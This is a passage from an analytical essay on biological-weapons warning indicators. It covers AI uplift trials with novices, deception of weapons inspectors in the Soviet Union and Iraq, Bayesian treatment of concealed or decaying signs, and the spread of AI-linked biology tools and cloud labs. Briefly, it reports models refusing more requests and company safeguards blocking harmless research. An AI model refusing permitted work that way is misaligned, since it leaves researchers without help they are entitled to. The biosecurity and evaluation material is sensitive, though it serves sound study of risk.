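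Tests done on a computer gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes 57 novices who worked through eight sets of biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

| Trial | People | Where they worked | Result for those with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | On paper | Slightly higher scores, not significant |
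| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) | 10 | Laboratory | Somewhat better, but too few people to tell |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 | Computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory | 5.2 per cent finished, against 6.6 per cent without AI |

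*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would have predicted this. But the people, the tasks and some of the models differed between the trials, so the gap between 4.16 and roughly 1 does not measure how much tacit knowledge matters.

The laboratory result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group to complete the core tasks. With the numbers they actually got, they estimate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. It would therefore have missed a doubling 64 per cent of the time. If AI had no effect, a trial run to the usual standard would find nothing about 95 per cent of the time.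 The likelihood ratio of finding nothing is 64 divided by 95, or about 0.67. A reader who had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely should afterwards give the doubling about a 40 per cent chance. For a tripling, which the trial had a 73 per cent chance of detecting, the same sum gives about 22 per cent. (The AI group did slightly worse, which counts a little further against a large benefit.)

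In November 2026 a team from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), looked at one task that began with a decision made entirely at a computer. In the original records, 56 people in the AI group got that decision right, but only 12 of them (21 per cent) went on to succeed in the laboratory. The 56 included anyone who asked for the right materials, even if they also asked for wrong ones. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had tried a plan that could have worked. The success rate among them was 41 per cent, which suggests that poor laboratory skills explained fewer of the failures than the original records implied.

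So a good part of the failure came from the models, which often gave bad advice that the novices could not recognise. The researchers also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Nobody knows whether the people who tried a hopeless plan would have succeeded with a sound one, so 41 per cent is an upper bound. Still, a careful team running a trial designed to capture practical skill was misled by what was easiest to record.

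### What people who run these trials worry about

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials or were running them in the summer of 2025 for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. (An RCT is a randomised controlled trial, the method doctors use to test drugs.) Six of the 16 trials they discussed concerned biology. The interviewees trusted the method in general but doubted how well it suits AI.

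A developer can alter an AI model halfway through a trial without telling anyone, whereas a drug trial tests one fixed substance. One interviewee had noticed the same model starting to refuse far more requests. It is also difficult to keep control groups from using AI, because almost anyone can open a chatbot, while patients who don't receive an experimental drug can rarely get it elsewhere. Active Site blocked AI tools on its devices and network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still admitted to using them occasionally.

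Other problems concern how far a trial's results generalize. Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they recruit students and hope the difference doesn't matter much. They also can't study every route to the goal, so they choose one, and one interviewee warned that finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule it out on the others. Policymakers also tend to conflate how well people use a model now with how well they will use it after a few years of practice. A trial measures the first, but someone deciding whether to release the model needs to know the second.

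Paskov and colleagues also describe what one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. If evaluators compare each new model only with the latest ones already in use, every step can look small while the total change becomes large. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how this could happen. Reflection, an American AI company, had novices plan a harmful project on paper with either its new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, a Chinese model already available. Those with Beam scored lower. This comparison is sensible before a release, because a model that adds nothing to what people already have adds little danger. But it does not measure how much Kimi K3 helps compared with no AI at all. Reflection says that the test does not capture tacit knowledge or laboratory skill, and it has begun trials in a laboratory.

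The interviews also have limits. Only one of the 16 people interviewed worked for an AI company, although companies run many of the most important trials. Two of the paper's ten authors also worked on the Active Site trial. Their involvement partly makes the complaints believable, since they had little to gain from casting doubt on their own method.

Such trials are also slow. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and had a researcher on the Active Site team, points out that companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out while the novices were still in the laboratory. The results appeared six months after the trial ended, and described models that few people would have chosen by then. METR's researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether developers are still interpreting the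 quicker computer tests correctly. The Active Site trial cost 1.9 million dollars, but finding people who can organise such a trial is a bigger obstacle than money.

Some researchers would drop the yes-or-no answer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that a good uplift study should describe in detail how AI changes the way people work, and that formal significance tests make little sense for this. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues supports that view, since reading the notebooks revealed something the success rates did not show. But descriptions are harder to compare from year to year, and a developer that wants to release its model can more easily find reassurance in them.

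### In defence of counting

Measurable indicators have the advantage that outsiders can check them. One of the most useful pieces of evidence in the long dispute over the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk was the number of cases in each household. In the 1980s, many people did not believe American officials who made less checkable claims about Soviet weapons, although those officials were often right. An expert's impression that a foreign team is skilled can be wrong, and nobody outside a secret service can check it.

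The Active Site trial happened to test some of those feelings. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
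|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but were the least accurate. There were only 17 of them, so a larger group might not rank last, but their deep practical experience clearly didn't prevent a large error. They may have forgotten how difficult the work is for a beginner.

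Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median was 0.3 per cent before the forecasters saw the results and 0.2 per cent afterwards. More importantly, their answers moved closer together, probably in part because they had also seen one another's forecasts by then. They said their median would rise to 0.7 per cent if a later trial found 25 per cent of the AI group succeeding against 5 per cent of the others. Grabo would have recognised this procedure, in which people who disagreed named a development in advance and stated how much it would change their minds, which is hard to do with a quality no one can measure.

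Another, more direct reply to Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is that the barrier they describe may be lower than they think, or falling. Jia and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, place laboratory skills on a scale, from manual techniques that a beginner can learn in days or weeks to the judgement needed to diagnose a failure that no manual covers, which takes years to develop. They accept that expert judgement is a real obstacle, but they object to treating all these skills as a single barrier and think biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on it.

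Much of their evidence concerns students, who had teachers, but Active Site's novices had none. More than nine in ten of the novices failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks. Both groups, however, did much better than the researchers expected at one basic technique that biologists usually learn from a mentor. Basic skills therefore came more easily than the tacit-knowledge argument implies, but nearly everyone still failed to put the tasks together.

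AI might make practical skill, which is hard to measure, less important in two ways. A model can give some of the advice that an experienced colleague would give, which is what the virology questions test, and machines can do some of the handling. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models match or exceed human experts on tasks that combine biology with programming, and that one model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to complete a routine procedure. This is modest evidence, because it is one demonstration in a laboratory that already had a robot and staff who could run it. But if the trend continues, practical skill will decide fewer outcomes, and the things that analysts can count will become more informative than they were for the Soviet Union or Aum. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about management would be less affected, because a program with feuding teams and a deluded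 leader can misuse good advice too.

### What a model can do and what anyone is doing

The name "early warning system" can mislead, because intelligence indicators track what people do, while a biology test measures what a model can do. The model would get the same high score whether or not any government or group was trying to build a weapon, so the score has a likelihood ratio of 1 on whether a given country is running a program. It provides no more evidence about any particular suspect than the State Department's remark that China could probably use publicly available AI.

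Grabo's argument that a costly military build-up reveals an intention to use it doesn't carry over to AI either. AI capabilities have also grown enormously and at great expense, but technology companies paid for that growth, for commercial reasons. People who might misuse a model therefore didn't have to reveal their intentions by spending their own money.

The scores still help analysts judge a threat. If trials showed that AI let untrained people finish difficult laboratory work, an analyst would have to take a small hostile group with no scientists more seriously. The same report about such a group would justify a faster response because the group would be more likely to succeed, although the trial results would not make it more likely that the group had started work on a weapon.

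Even as measures of software, the trials cover the easiest part of the problem to study, because novices are plentiful and a standard task has a clear finish. METR's researcher notes that the Active Site trial addressed only one kind of threat, and that testing whether AI helps teams of experts do something new will be much harder. Experts are expensive to recruit, success at original research is difficult to define, and the work itself could be dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. A state program would employ hundreds of such people, and we can infer very little about what AI would do for them from the 5.2 per cent of beginners who finished in Massachusetts.

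## What happens when the watched party hides or misleads?

A government that runs a forbidden weapons program can hide true signs of it, which intelligence officers call denial, or supply false ones, which they call deception. Bruce (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*, adds that deception can use true information selected to mislead.

Grabo distinguishes deception from ordinary secrecy. Secrecy may leave an opponent unaware that anything is coming, but it seldom makes him prepare for the wrong thing. She thought governments save elaborate deception for rare and important occasions because it works best for governments that others have learned to believe. Her examples are mostly military operations, in which the deception has to last for weeks or months. The Soviet Union had to maintain its story about biological weapons for about twenty years after it signed the treaty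 banning them, which gave outsiders far longer to notice contradictions.

### Why deception usually works

The American scholar Barton Whaley studied 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Heuer (1981) reports in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* that deception succeeded in 91 per cent of the cases where someone tried it, and that 79 per cent of the cases exploited something the victim already believed. Some warning of the truth was available in every case, but it rarely helped.

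The 91 per cent is probably too high as a general rate, because historians are more likely to write about surprise attacks than failed deceptions. The finding about existing beliefs is more useful, and Heuer explains it with experiments on how people judge evidence. People fit new information into what they already think. Analysts are especially prone to this because their evidence arrives in small pieces, none of which is enough to change their minds. Reinforcing a victim's existing belief is therefore easier than changing it, because the victim will explain away evidence against it, including leaks of the truth.

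Heuer's most extreme example comes from the Second World War, when British intelligence secretly controlled a number of German spies. The British tried to discredit one of them so that the Germans would trust the others more. The Germans refused to believe he had changed sides, however blatantly he behaved.

Experience with deception gives little protection against it. According to Grabo, Whaley found that the same few tricks worked again and again, even on people who had used them. He also found that victims almost never learned of the deception plan in time, because so few people knew about it. Deceivers often mislead their own side too, so an honest prisoner or a genuine document can be wrong. Before the attack on Suez in 1956, the British military staff did not know that their government had a secret agreement with Israel.

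Soviet denials in the 1970s fit what many Western officials already believed, that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones. A generation later, Western officials accepted false claims from Curveball, an Iraqi defector who seems to have acted alone, because the claims fit their belief that Iraq had a biological weapons program.

### What a missing sign is worth

Concealment also changes how much an indicator should shift a probability estimate. In the invented set of 10,000 facilities, 200 of them illicit, the sign was present at 90 per cent of illicit facilities and 30 per cent of lawful ones. Its absence cut the probability that a facility was illicit from 2 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

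Now suppose the illicit programs hide the sign, so that observers see it at only 30 per cent of them. Observers then see it equally often at both kinds of facility. The likelihood ratio of not seeing it is 70 divided by 70, or 1, and the probability that a facility is illicit stays at 2 per cent. An analyst who still uses the old figure of 90 per cent will report 0.3 per cent and be wrongly reassured. Among the 7,000 facilities where nobody sees the sign, he expects about 20 illicit ones, but there are 140.

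Analysts seldom know whether a program is hiding a particular sign, but they can allow for the possibility. If they think there is an even chance that a program hides it, they should expect to see it at 60 per cent of programs, halfway between the 90 per cent expected if none hid it and the 30 per cent expected if all did. The table shows the results for several levels of concealment.

| Share of illicit programs where observers can see the sign | Probability that a facility is illicit if they see it | Probability if they do not |
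|---|---|---|
| 90% (no concealment) | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 2.6% |

In the bottom row, illicit programs hide the sign so thoroughly that a facility without it is slightly more suspicious than average. This is a valid form of the CIA's argument that Iraq's mobile plants must be well hidden because nobody could find them. But even if every illicit program hid the sign perfectly, its absence would raise the probability of an illicit program only to 2.8 per cent, because most lawful facilities don't show it either.

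False signs also make an indicator less useful, because it then appears more often where there is no program and analysts learn less from seeing it.

### Suspecting too much

An analyst who worries about deception can easily see it everywhere, because almost any evidence can fit the theory that someone is lying. Heuer argues that once analysts assume deception, the idea is "almost immune to disconfirmation". Deception is also a satisfying explanation because it blames confusion and accidents on an enemy's plan.

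Whaley found ten cases in which one side obtained the other's detailed plans before an attack. Five sets of plans were genuine and five were fake. The recipients believed all five fakes and dismissed four of the five genuine plans, so they were right only once, which is worse than chance. The sample is small, but the result is what Heuer would expect. The fakes were presumably written to match what the recipients believed, and an enemy's real plan often doesn't match those beliefs.

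In November 1977 Israeli military intelligence judged that Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was most likely a trick to cover preparations for an attack. Sadat made the visit that month. The CIA had a similar but longer episode under James Angleton, its head of counterintelligence until 1974, who believed in a pervasive Soviet deception. For about a decade, the defector Yuri Nosenko was suspected of being part of a Soviet "master plot". Bruce, who worked on deception at the CIA in the 1980s, recalls that the experience left senior officers hostile to the subject. Some of them treated Soviet deception as an imaginary problem even when the White House was demanding more work on it.

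Heuer doubted that collecting more information would do much to help analysts detect deception, because extra information tends to increase their confidence more than their accuracy. He was also wary of telling them to be more alert, because an alert analyst throws out evidence that looks false to him, which is usually whatever contradicts what he already thinks. He preferred to treat deception as one of several hypotheses and ask what observers ought to see if each were true.

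In *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, a chapter of his 1999 book, Richards Heuer warns analysts not to reject the deception hypothesis just because there is no evidence for it, since a competent deceiver leaves little. That is sensible at the start of an inquiry, but analysts who keep the hypothesis indefinitely repeat Angleton's mistake of holding a suspicion that nothing could disprove. They need evidence that could count against the hypothesis, from a source the suspected deceiver does not control.

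Grabo similarly tells analysts to separate the mass of doubtful material from facts and from reports by people with no motive to deceive, and then to "keep your eyes on the hardware". A general can't attack without moving his army, whatever statements he issues. Biological programs have much less hardware that is unmistakably military, so the evidence that exposed them came mainly from people who had left them, records kept abroad and inspectors who compared one account with another.

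### Visitors at Soviet sites, 1991 to 1994

After Pasechnik's defection, Mikhail Gorbachev invited British and American experts to see some of the institutes he had described. David Kelly, a British microbiologist and the only person to take part in all the visits in all three countries, describes what followed in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). The two sides spent months negotiating the length of each visit, the size of the team and the conditions of access, which gave the hosts time to prepare. Smithson writes that the Soviet leadership had approved a plan to admit foreigners only to sites that staff had carefully cleaned, and that Gorbachev separately ordered weapons work to resume afterwards.

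In January 1991 the visitors went to four Biopreparat institutes, which they had chosen because Pasechnik knew them well. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials kept them out of some laboratories, citing quarantine rules. At Koltsovo in Siberia, technical staff said they were researching smallpox, which vaccination had already wiped out, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts gave harmless explanations for specialised equipment, but Kelly did not believe them.

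Refusing to admit inspectors is weak evidence of a weapons program, because lawful organisations do it too. When Russian experts asked to see two Pfizer sites in 1994, the drug company was so worried about its commercial secrets that it let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore personally intervened. The contradiction at Koltsovo was much stronger evidence, because staff at an ordinary research institute have little reason to disagree with their superiors about which disease they study.

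In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States signed a joint statement, usually called the Trilateral Agreement, that allowed short-notice visits to non-military biological sites. That November a Russian commission investigated Pasechnik's institute, with British and American observers present. The observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The commission found nothing wrong with the institute's current work, a conclusion the observers thought superficial.

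Foreign teams made four more site visits in October 1993 and January 1994, including a return to Obolensk. At the three new sites, they found buildings and safety equipment that made little sense for the work their hosts described. Smithson takes these observations as proof that visitors can learn a lot even at prepared sites. Kelly agrees that the visits produced evidence of Soviet violations from 1975 to 1991, but says they never produced a "smoking gun".

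The visitors could recognise a poor explanation because they already had a good account from Pasechnik to compare it with. What they saw matched his description of the sites he knew, which made his claims about other places more believable. Ken Alibek had taken part in the early visits on the Soviet side, and after moving to the United States in 1992 he confirmed that Soviet officials had deceived the visitors.

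If inspectors judge what they see by a defector's story, their report is not fully independent support for that story. Kelly concedes that other intelligence influenced the technical assessments. The visits were better evidence about the past than the present, and by 2002 Western experts disagreed about whether the Russian program was still running, dormant or beyond revival. The visits never reached the military sites, which Russia kept closed. Kelly considered Biopreparat only the periphery of the program, so in his view the foreigners had never seen its centre.

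The process lapsed after the Russian foreign minister wrote to his American counterpart in April 1996 and received no answer. Kelly believes it also did unintended harm, because the American drug industry's anger over the visits to Pfizer contributed to Washington's rejection in 2001 of a draft agreement on inspections under the BWC.

### UN inspectors in Iraq, 1991 to 1998

Some of the experts who had visited Soviet sites later worked in Iraq for the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council had assigned to eliminate Iraq's banned weapons after the Gulf War. UNSCOM had far more power than the visitors to Russia because Iraq had lost the war and inspectors could return for years instead of staying two days.

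Iraq at first denied having had an offensive biological program. Saddam Hussein had ordered his son-in-law, Hussein Kamal, to destroy the weapons before inspectors arrived, and officials prepared a civilian explanation for the main production plant. Smithson reports that the program's chief scientist made her staff sign a document accepting execution if they revealed what they had done. Some inspectors still concluded during their first biological inspection that the Iraqis were lying.

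Some of the inspectors' best evidence was a mismatch between how much growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, Iraq imported and how much its hospitals used. Iraq had ordered tons of it from a British company. Its hospitals used only about 200 kilograms a year, according to *FDA Experience with Medical Countermeasures under the Animal Rule*, a medical article that recounts the episode. Smithson puts one 1988 purchase, supposedly for the health ministry, at 40 tons, which would have lasted the hospitals about 200 years at their usual rate.

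Growth medium is highly dual-use, so buying it would not normally suggest a weapons program. Iraq's purchase became strong evidence when inspectors compared it with what Iraqi hospitals needed, because a health ministry has no ordinary reason to buy a 200-year supply. The British company's sales were also outside Iraq's control. The equipment purchases that worried American analysts in 2002 were much weaker evidence.

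Smithson credits the inspectors' persistence for Iraq's confession in 1995. Kelly, who advised UNSCOM and led inspections himself, puts more weight on insiders, and writes that both Iraq and the Soviet Union denied everything until an important defector came forward. The order of events partly supports both. Under pressure from the inspectors, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. It admitted putting them into weapons only after Kamal defected to Jordan on 7 August.

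UNSCOM had Iraq's main production plant destroyed in 1996. Smithson thinks the inspections effectively ended the program, but few were confident of that at the time. In 1999 *Nuclear Blindness* reported that UNSCOM had "no confidence" that Iraq had given up. Three years later Kelly thought it only "remotely possible" that Iraq and Russia had both truly ended their programs, though it turned out that Iraq had.

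Iraq denied having weapons both when it had them and after it had destroyed them, so its later denials were worthless as evidence. It had also destroyed the weapons secretly, with no inspectors present. This deception helped produce the false American estimate of 2002, years after the weapons were gone.

### A false sign from the United States

The United States also ran a deception about biological weapons, and it may have made the Soviet problem worse. Leitenberg describes a campaign that the FBI and the US Army began in 1965 to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. The campaign continued after President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. Its organisers used a double agent, whom Moscow believed was its own spy, to pass on the false claim that the Americans were secretly continuing their program.

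Other parts of the American government did not know about this. The National Security Council and the CIA found out early in 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Before the CIA found out, an analyst there keeping the kind of chronology that Grabo recommended could not have included the messages.

The Soviet leadership approved the huge expansion of its biological weapons program at the end of 1971, a few months after the last messages. Leitenberg calls the operation "incomprehensibly foolish" but concludes that it did not affect the decision. He interviewed former Soviet officials and senior scientists from the program, and he notes that the Central Committee papers he obtained contain no reference to the American messages. He and Zilinskas were less definite in their 2012 history. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they called the operation "a horrendous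 mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their own program.

The two positions are compatible, because a message can strengthen a belief without changing a decision. But the evidence that the American messages had no effect is weaker than Leitenberg's conclusion suggests. The papers date from 1986 to 1992, when officials had little reason to mention a spy's reports from 1970, even if those reports had once mattered. The interviews are better evidence, though in such a secretive system the people he spoke to may never have known what the leaders read in 1971. The strongest argument for his conclusion is that other factors, above all the scientists' campaign for modern biology, are enough to explain the decision. The American messages were probably not necessary for the expansion, but they may have made it easier to defend.

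Stopping the messages would not necessarily have undone their effect, because an impression can persist after the evidence for it has been discredited. Heuer describes an experiment in which volunteers tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. Researchers told some of them, chosen at random, that they were good at it and others that they were bad. The volunteers kept believing this even after the researchers explained that the results were made up.

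Soviet officials were still accusing the Americans twenty years later. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites, saw the derelict remains of the old program and claimed that the United States was keeping a capability in reserve. The claim is poor evidence of what Soviet officials believed. Kelly saw it as an obvious attempt to match Western complaints, and Smithson writes that, after the trip, military leaders in Moscow asked Alibek and others for reports that would help them argue for keeping the Soviet program.

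### False data in AI-assisted monitoring

A few writers have asked what would happen if someone tampered with the data that AI systems would use to watch for violations of the Biological Weapons Convention. DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025) warn in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay published by the US National Defense University, that false health data could obscure the origin of an outbreak or set off a false alarm. They add that a government could use distorted evidence to accuse a rival of breaking the treaty. They cite no case in which any of this has happened.

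DiEuliis and colleagues want developers to make such systems explain their results in a form that other countries can trust, and governments to test how well the systems withstand manipulation. They also recommend combining public health data with other intelligence, so that false data are more likely to be noticed. UNSCOM's inspectors did something similar by hand when they compared a British company's sales with the needs of Iraqi hospitals.

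## How do indicators lose their value?

Indicator decay is the loss of an indicator's diagnostic value over time. It can happen even when nobody hides or fakes anything, and a list that was sound when analysts wrote it can be misleading a few years later. Lawful activity may come to look like hostile activity, new technology may change what a weapons program needs, or the watched party may learn what its opponents are looking for.

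### How decay changes the odds

In the invented set of 10,000 facilities, 200 of them illicit, the sign appeared at 90 per cent of illicit facilities and 30 per cent of lawful ones. Suppose the sign is a machine, and its price falls until 60 per cent of lawful facilities own one. The probability that a facility with the machine is illicit then falls from 5.8 per cent to 3 per cent, even though the weapons programs have not changed.

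Suppose instead that lawful laboratories buy no more machines than before, but a new technique lets half of the programs that used the machine do without it. The probability again falls to 3 per cent, but analysts using the old indicator will make different mistakes.

| | Facilities with the sign | Probability that one of them is illicit | Illicit programs without the sign | Probability that a facility without it is illicit |
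|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 3,120 | 5.8% | 20 | 0.3% |
| Lawful use doubles | 6,060 | 3.0% | 20 | 0.5% |
| Half the programs stop needing it | 3,030 | 3.0% | 110 | 1.6% |

When lawful use of the machine spreads, analysts have to check nearly twice as many facilities to find the same 180 programs. When programs stop needing the machine, the workload hardly changes, but analysts miss 110 programs instead of 20. The figures would be the same if programs learned to hide the machine instead.

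Analysts can often follow the spread of lawful use, because manufacturers advertise and laboratories publish. Changes inside a secret program are much harder to follow, and analysts may learn of them only after being surprised.

Indicators can also lose their value without any deception, when the party being watched changes for its own reasons. Grabo considered the record of China's 1950 intervention in Korea invaluable for writing indicator lists. But Chinese forces and procedures had changed by the time she wrote, so she warned that the record was not an absolute guide to what China would do in a similar situation.

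### India's nuclear tests

An indicator can lose its value when the watched party learns what its opponents can see, as India probably did before its nuclear tests of May 1998. In late 1995 American satellites detected preparations for a nuclear test at Pokharan, a desert site south-west of Delhi. The United States protested, and many observers believe this persuaded India to call off the test. But Best (1998) writes in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress, that the protest "may have provided the Indians insight" into what American intelligence could detect.

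In March 1998 the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party formed a government in India. Its manifesto had promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". Indian leaders told American officials that they were unlikely to act hastily. They kept their plan to test nuclear weapons within a small circle and took care to avoid preparations that satellites would easily detect. India tested on 11 May, and American intelligence had given no warning.

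By spring 1998, India had some idea which nuclear test preparations the Americans had noticed, so an analyst who saw none of them had much less reason to feel reassured than in early 1995.

George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, gave a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, ten days to find out what had gone wrong. Jeremiah's report is still secret, but he described its findings at a press conference. He put much of the blame on a mindset shared by analysts and policymakers, who did not believe the BJP would keep its promise. He recommended that the agencies consult outside experts on the region and encourage people to argue for hypotheses that contradicted the prevailing view. He also said the agencies collected far more satellite images than they could examine.

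Indicator decay therefore explains only part of the failure. The BJP's manifesto was public, and India's secrecy did not make it harder to see. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, also suggests that India's retreat in 1995 may have helped convince American analysts that it would not test in 1998. If so, the protest harmed later warning in two ways, by showing India what the satellites could see and by leading the analysts to expect India to back down again.

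The 1974 surprise is another reason not to attribute the 1998 failure entirely to indicator decay. Richelson finds the official reviews of the two failures "strikingly similar". In 1974 India had no comparable episode to learn from, and the reviewers blamed the low priority given to the subject and poor communication between agencies. Those problems could have led to a surprise in 1998 even if India had learned nothing.

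The United States may still have been right to protest in 1995. If the protest worked, it delayed a nuclear test by more than two years. Jeremiah accepted that the Americans had probably lost something by revealing what they knew, but he thought intelligence was valuable only if governments used it. A government can benefit from an indicator only by acting on it, which risks exposing it.

### A public list from February 2024

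Indicators about AI and biology have lost value mainly because the technology has spread. The best public example is a list in *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology* (2024), which LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues wrote at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sponsored the work but did not necessarily endorse its conclusions.

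LaLonde and colleagues list nine developments that might raise concern or lead officials to reassess the risk, and they stress that the list is incomplete. It includes language models linked to biological design tools, design tools combined with laboratory automation, and easier access to laboratories that people can run remotely. Another entry covers states with the necessary resources and skills that become leaders in AI, and a separate one covers such states that build technologically advanced biological industries.

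These entries made sense in early 2024. LaLonde and colleagues judged that a chatbot was in some circumstances about as useful for research as an ordinary web search. The specialist design tools were more powerful but harder to use, and linking them to a chatbot would give them an easy interface.

The link soon became common. Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, a review for NTI based partly on interviews from late 2025, found that it had "improved markedly", although the enzymes that such systems designed did not always work. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology and drug discovery. Its accompanying software connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, according to the spring edition of *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026).

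OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind only to approved customers. But *Meet Biomni* (Xin, 2026) reports that a Stanford-led team offers a biomedical research system free of charge, and that its developers say it can turn a plain-language request into an entire research workflow. Systems like this are AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026), a paper from an association of AI developers, cites tests in which agents already showed some ability to choose and operate biological tools.

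Some experts Teran consulted in early 2026 had noticed a pause in efforts to connect language models to outside biological tools, possibly because Anthropic and OpenAI had become more cautious. Researchers also complained that the companies' safeguards often blocked harmless work.

### From demonstration to commercial service

The best-known experiment in laboratory automation is the one that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, announced in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the companies connected GPT-5 to a laboratory where robots carry out experiments. The model designed a batch of experiments, the robots ran them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds, they tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. The best mixture cut the production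 cost by 40 per cent compared with the best earlier result.

The experiment covered only one protein and one production system, and people still had to handle the ingredients and improve the procedures. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* adds that GPT-5 once specified a negative amount of water to fit in as many ingredients as possible. The laboratory's staff ran those experiments anyway, at a slightly larger volume.

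Even so, two years after the MITRE list, a general-purpose language model was directing robots in a biology laboratory. This was still unusual enough for OpenAI to announce it as an achievement, but soon looked less remarkable. In June, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) described robots and AI running experiments around the clock, in fields from battery chemistry to cancer treatment. In September, Anthropic opened its own biology laboratory (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*).

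Remotely operated laboratories became a commercial service over the same period. On 2 March 2026 Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) launched its Cloud Lab, which gives researchers access to more than 70 instruments through a web browser. Microsoft then arranged for scientists who design experiments on its research platform to run them there, according to Lab Manager's *Microsoft and Ginkgo Bioworks Collaborate to Expand Access to Cloud Laboratory Infrastructure* (2026). Experts told Teran that such laboratories can automate particular procedures but still lack the flexibility of a human researcher.

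The entries about states are harder to date. Teran reports that the gap between the world's leading AI programs has narrowed and that Chinese models are increasingly competitive. At a science hub in Shanghai, researchers combine AI drug design, chemical synthesis, and tests on cells and animals in one place. Both developments fit the MITRE entries. The United States also fits them, and it already led the world in AI and had a huge biotechnology industry when MITRE published the list.

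### Which developments still single anyone out?

Using a language model linked to biological tools no longer distinguishes a suspicious user from an ordinary one, because drug companies pay for these models and students can use them for free. The same is true of using remotely run laboratories, which companies now sell as a convenience.

Laboratory robots are less common. In late 2025 Teran found that they were not widespread and that even advanced laboratories usually needed human help. But their best-known owners are technology companies, drug companies and universities. Even a rare sign has little diagnostic value if it is no more common in weapons programs than in lawful laboratories. Buying a robot, unlike national mobilisation, has many ordinary explanations.

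Only a few countries stand out for their progress in AI and biotechnology, but they stand out because they are rich and scientifically advanced. Like the State Department's remark about China and AI, such progress is very weak evidence of what any government has chosen to do.

Some entries are also too vague for anyone to say whether they have happened. Only two of the nine contain a number. One of these requires tools that predict how proteins fold or bind to exceed 90 per cent accuracy, but LaLonde and colleagues don't name the test that would measure it, so two careful analysts could disagree about whether a tool had passed. Other entries refer to "increased" accuracy or "easier" access, which will probably be true every year because the technology keeps improving.

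### The state of technology and the conduct of an actor

Seven of the nine MITRE entries describe what technology can do or how easily people can get it. The other two describe states' scientific and industrial strength. None describes a step that a government would take only if it wanted a weapon. Grabo defined an indicator as a step towards hostilities, and most of the entries don't meet that definition, although MITRE calls them indicators.

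LaLonde and colleagues offered the list to help officials decide when to reconsider the risk, not to identify culprits, and several entries worked well for that purpose. An official who noticed the OpenAI experiment in February 2026 had a good reason to revisit judgements made in 2024. But each entry can prompt such a review only once. Companies now sell access to remotely run laboratories, so the entry about them is always true and no longer helps officials decide when to look again.

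A list entry that has come true can still help people who maintain other lists. If analysts treated a technology as suspicious because few lawful laboratories had it, news that it has become common is a reason to reassess its diagnostic value.

Broad entries also have one advantage over the signs that failed in India. Publishing them does little harm, because no government can hide that language models have become easier to use. A specific sign of preparations at one test site is far more informative while the other side doesn't know anyone is watching for it, but it can lose most of that value after a single diplomatic protest.

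### When every model passes the test

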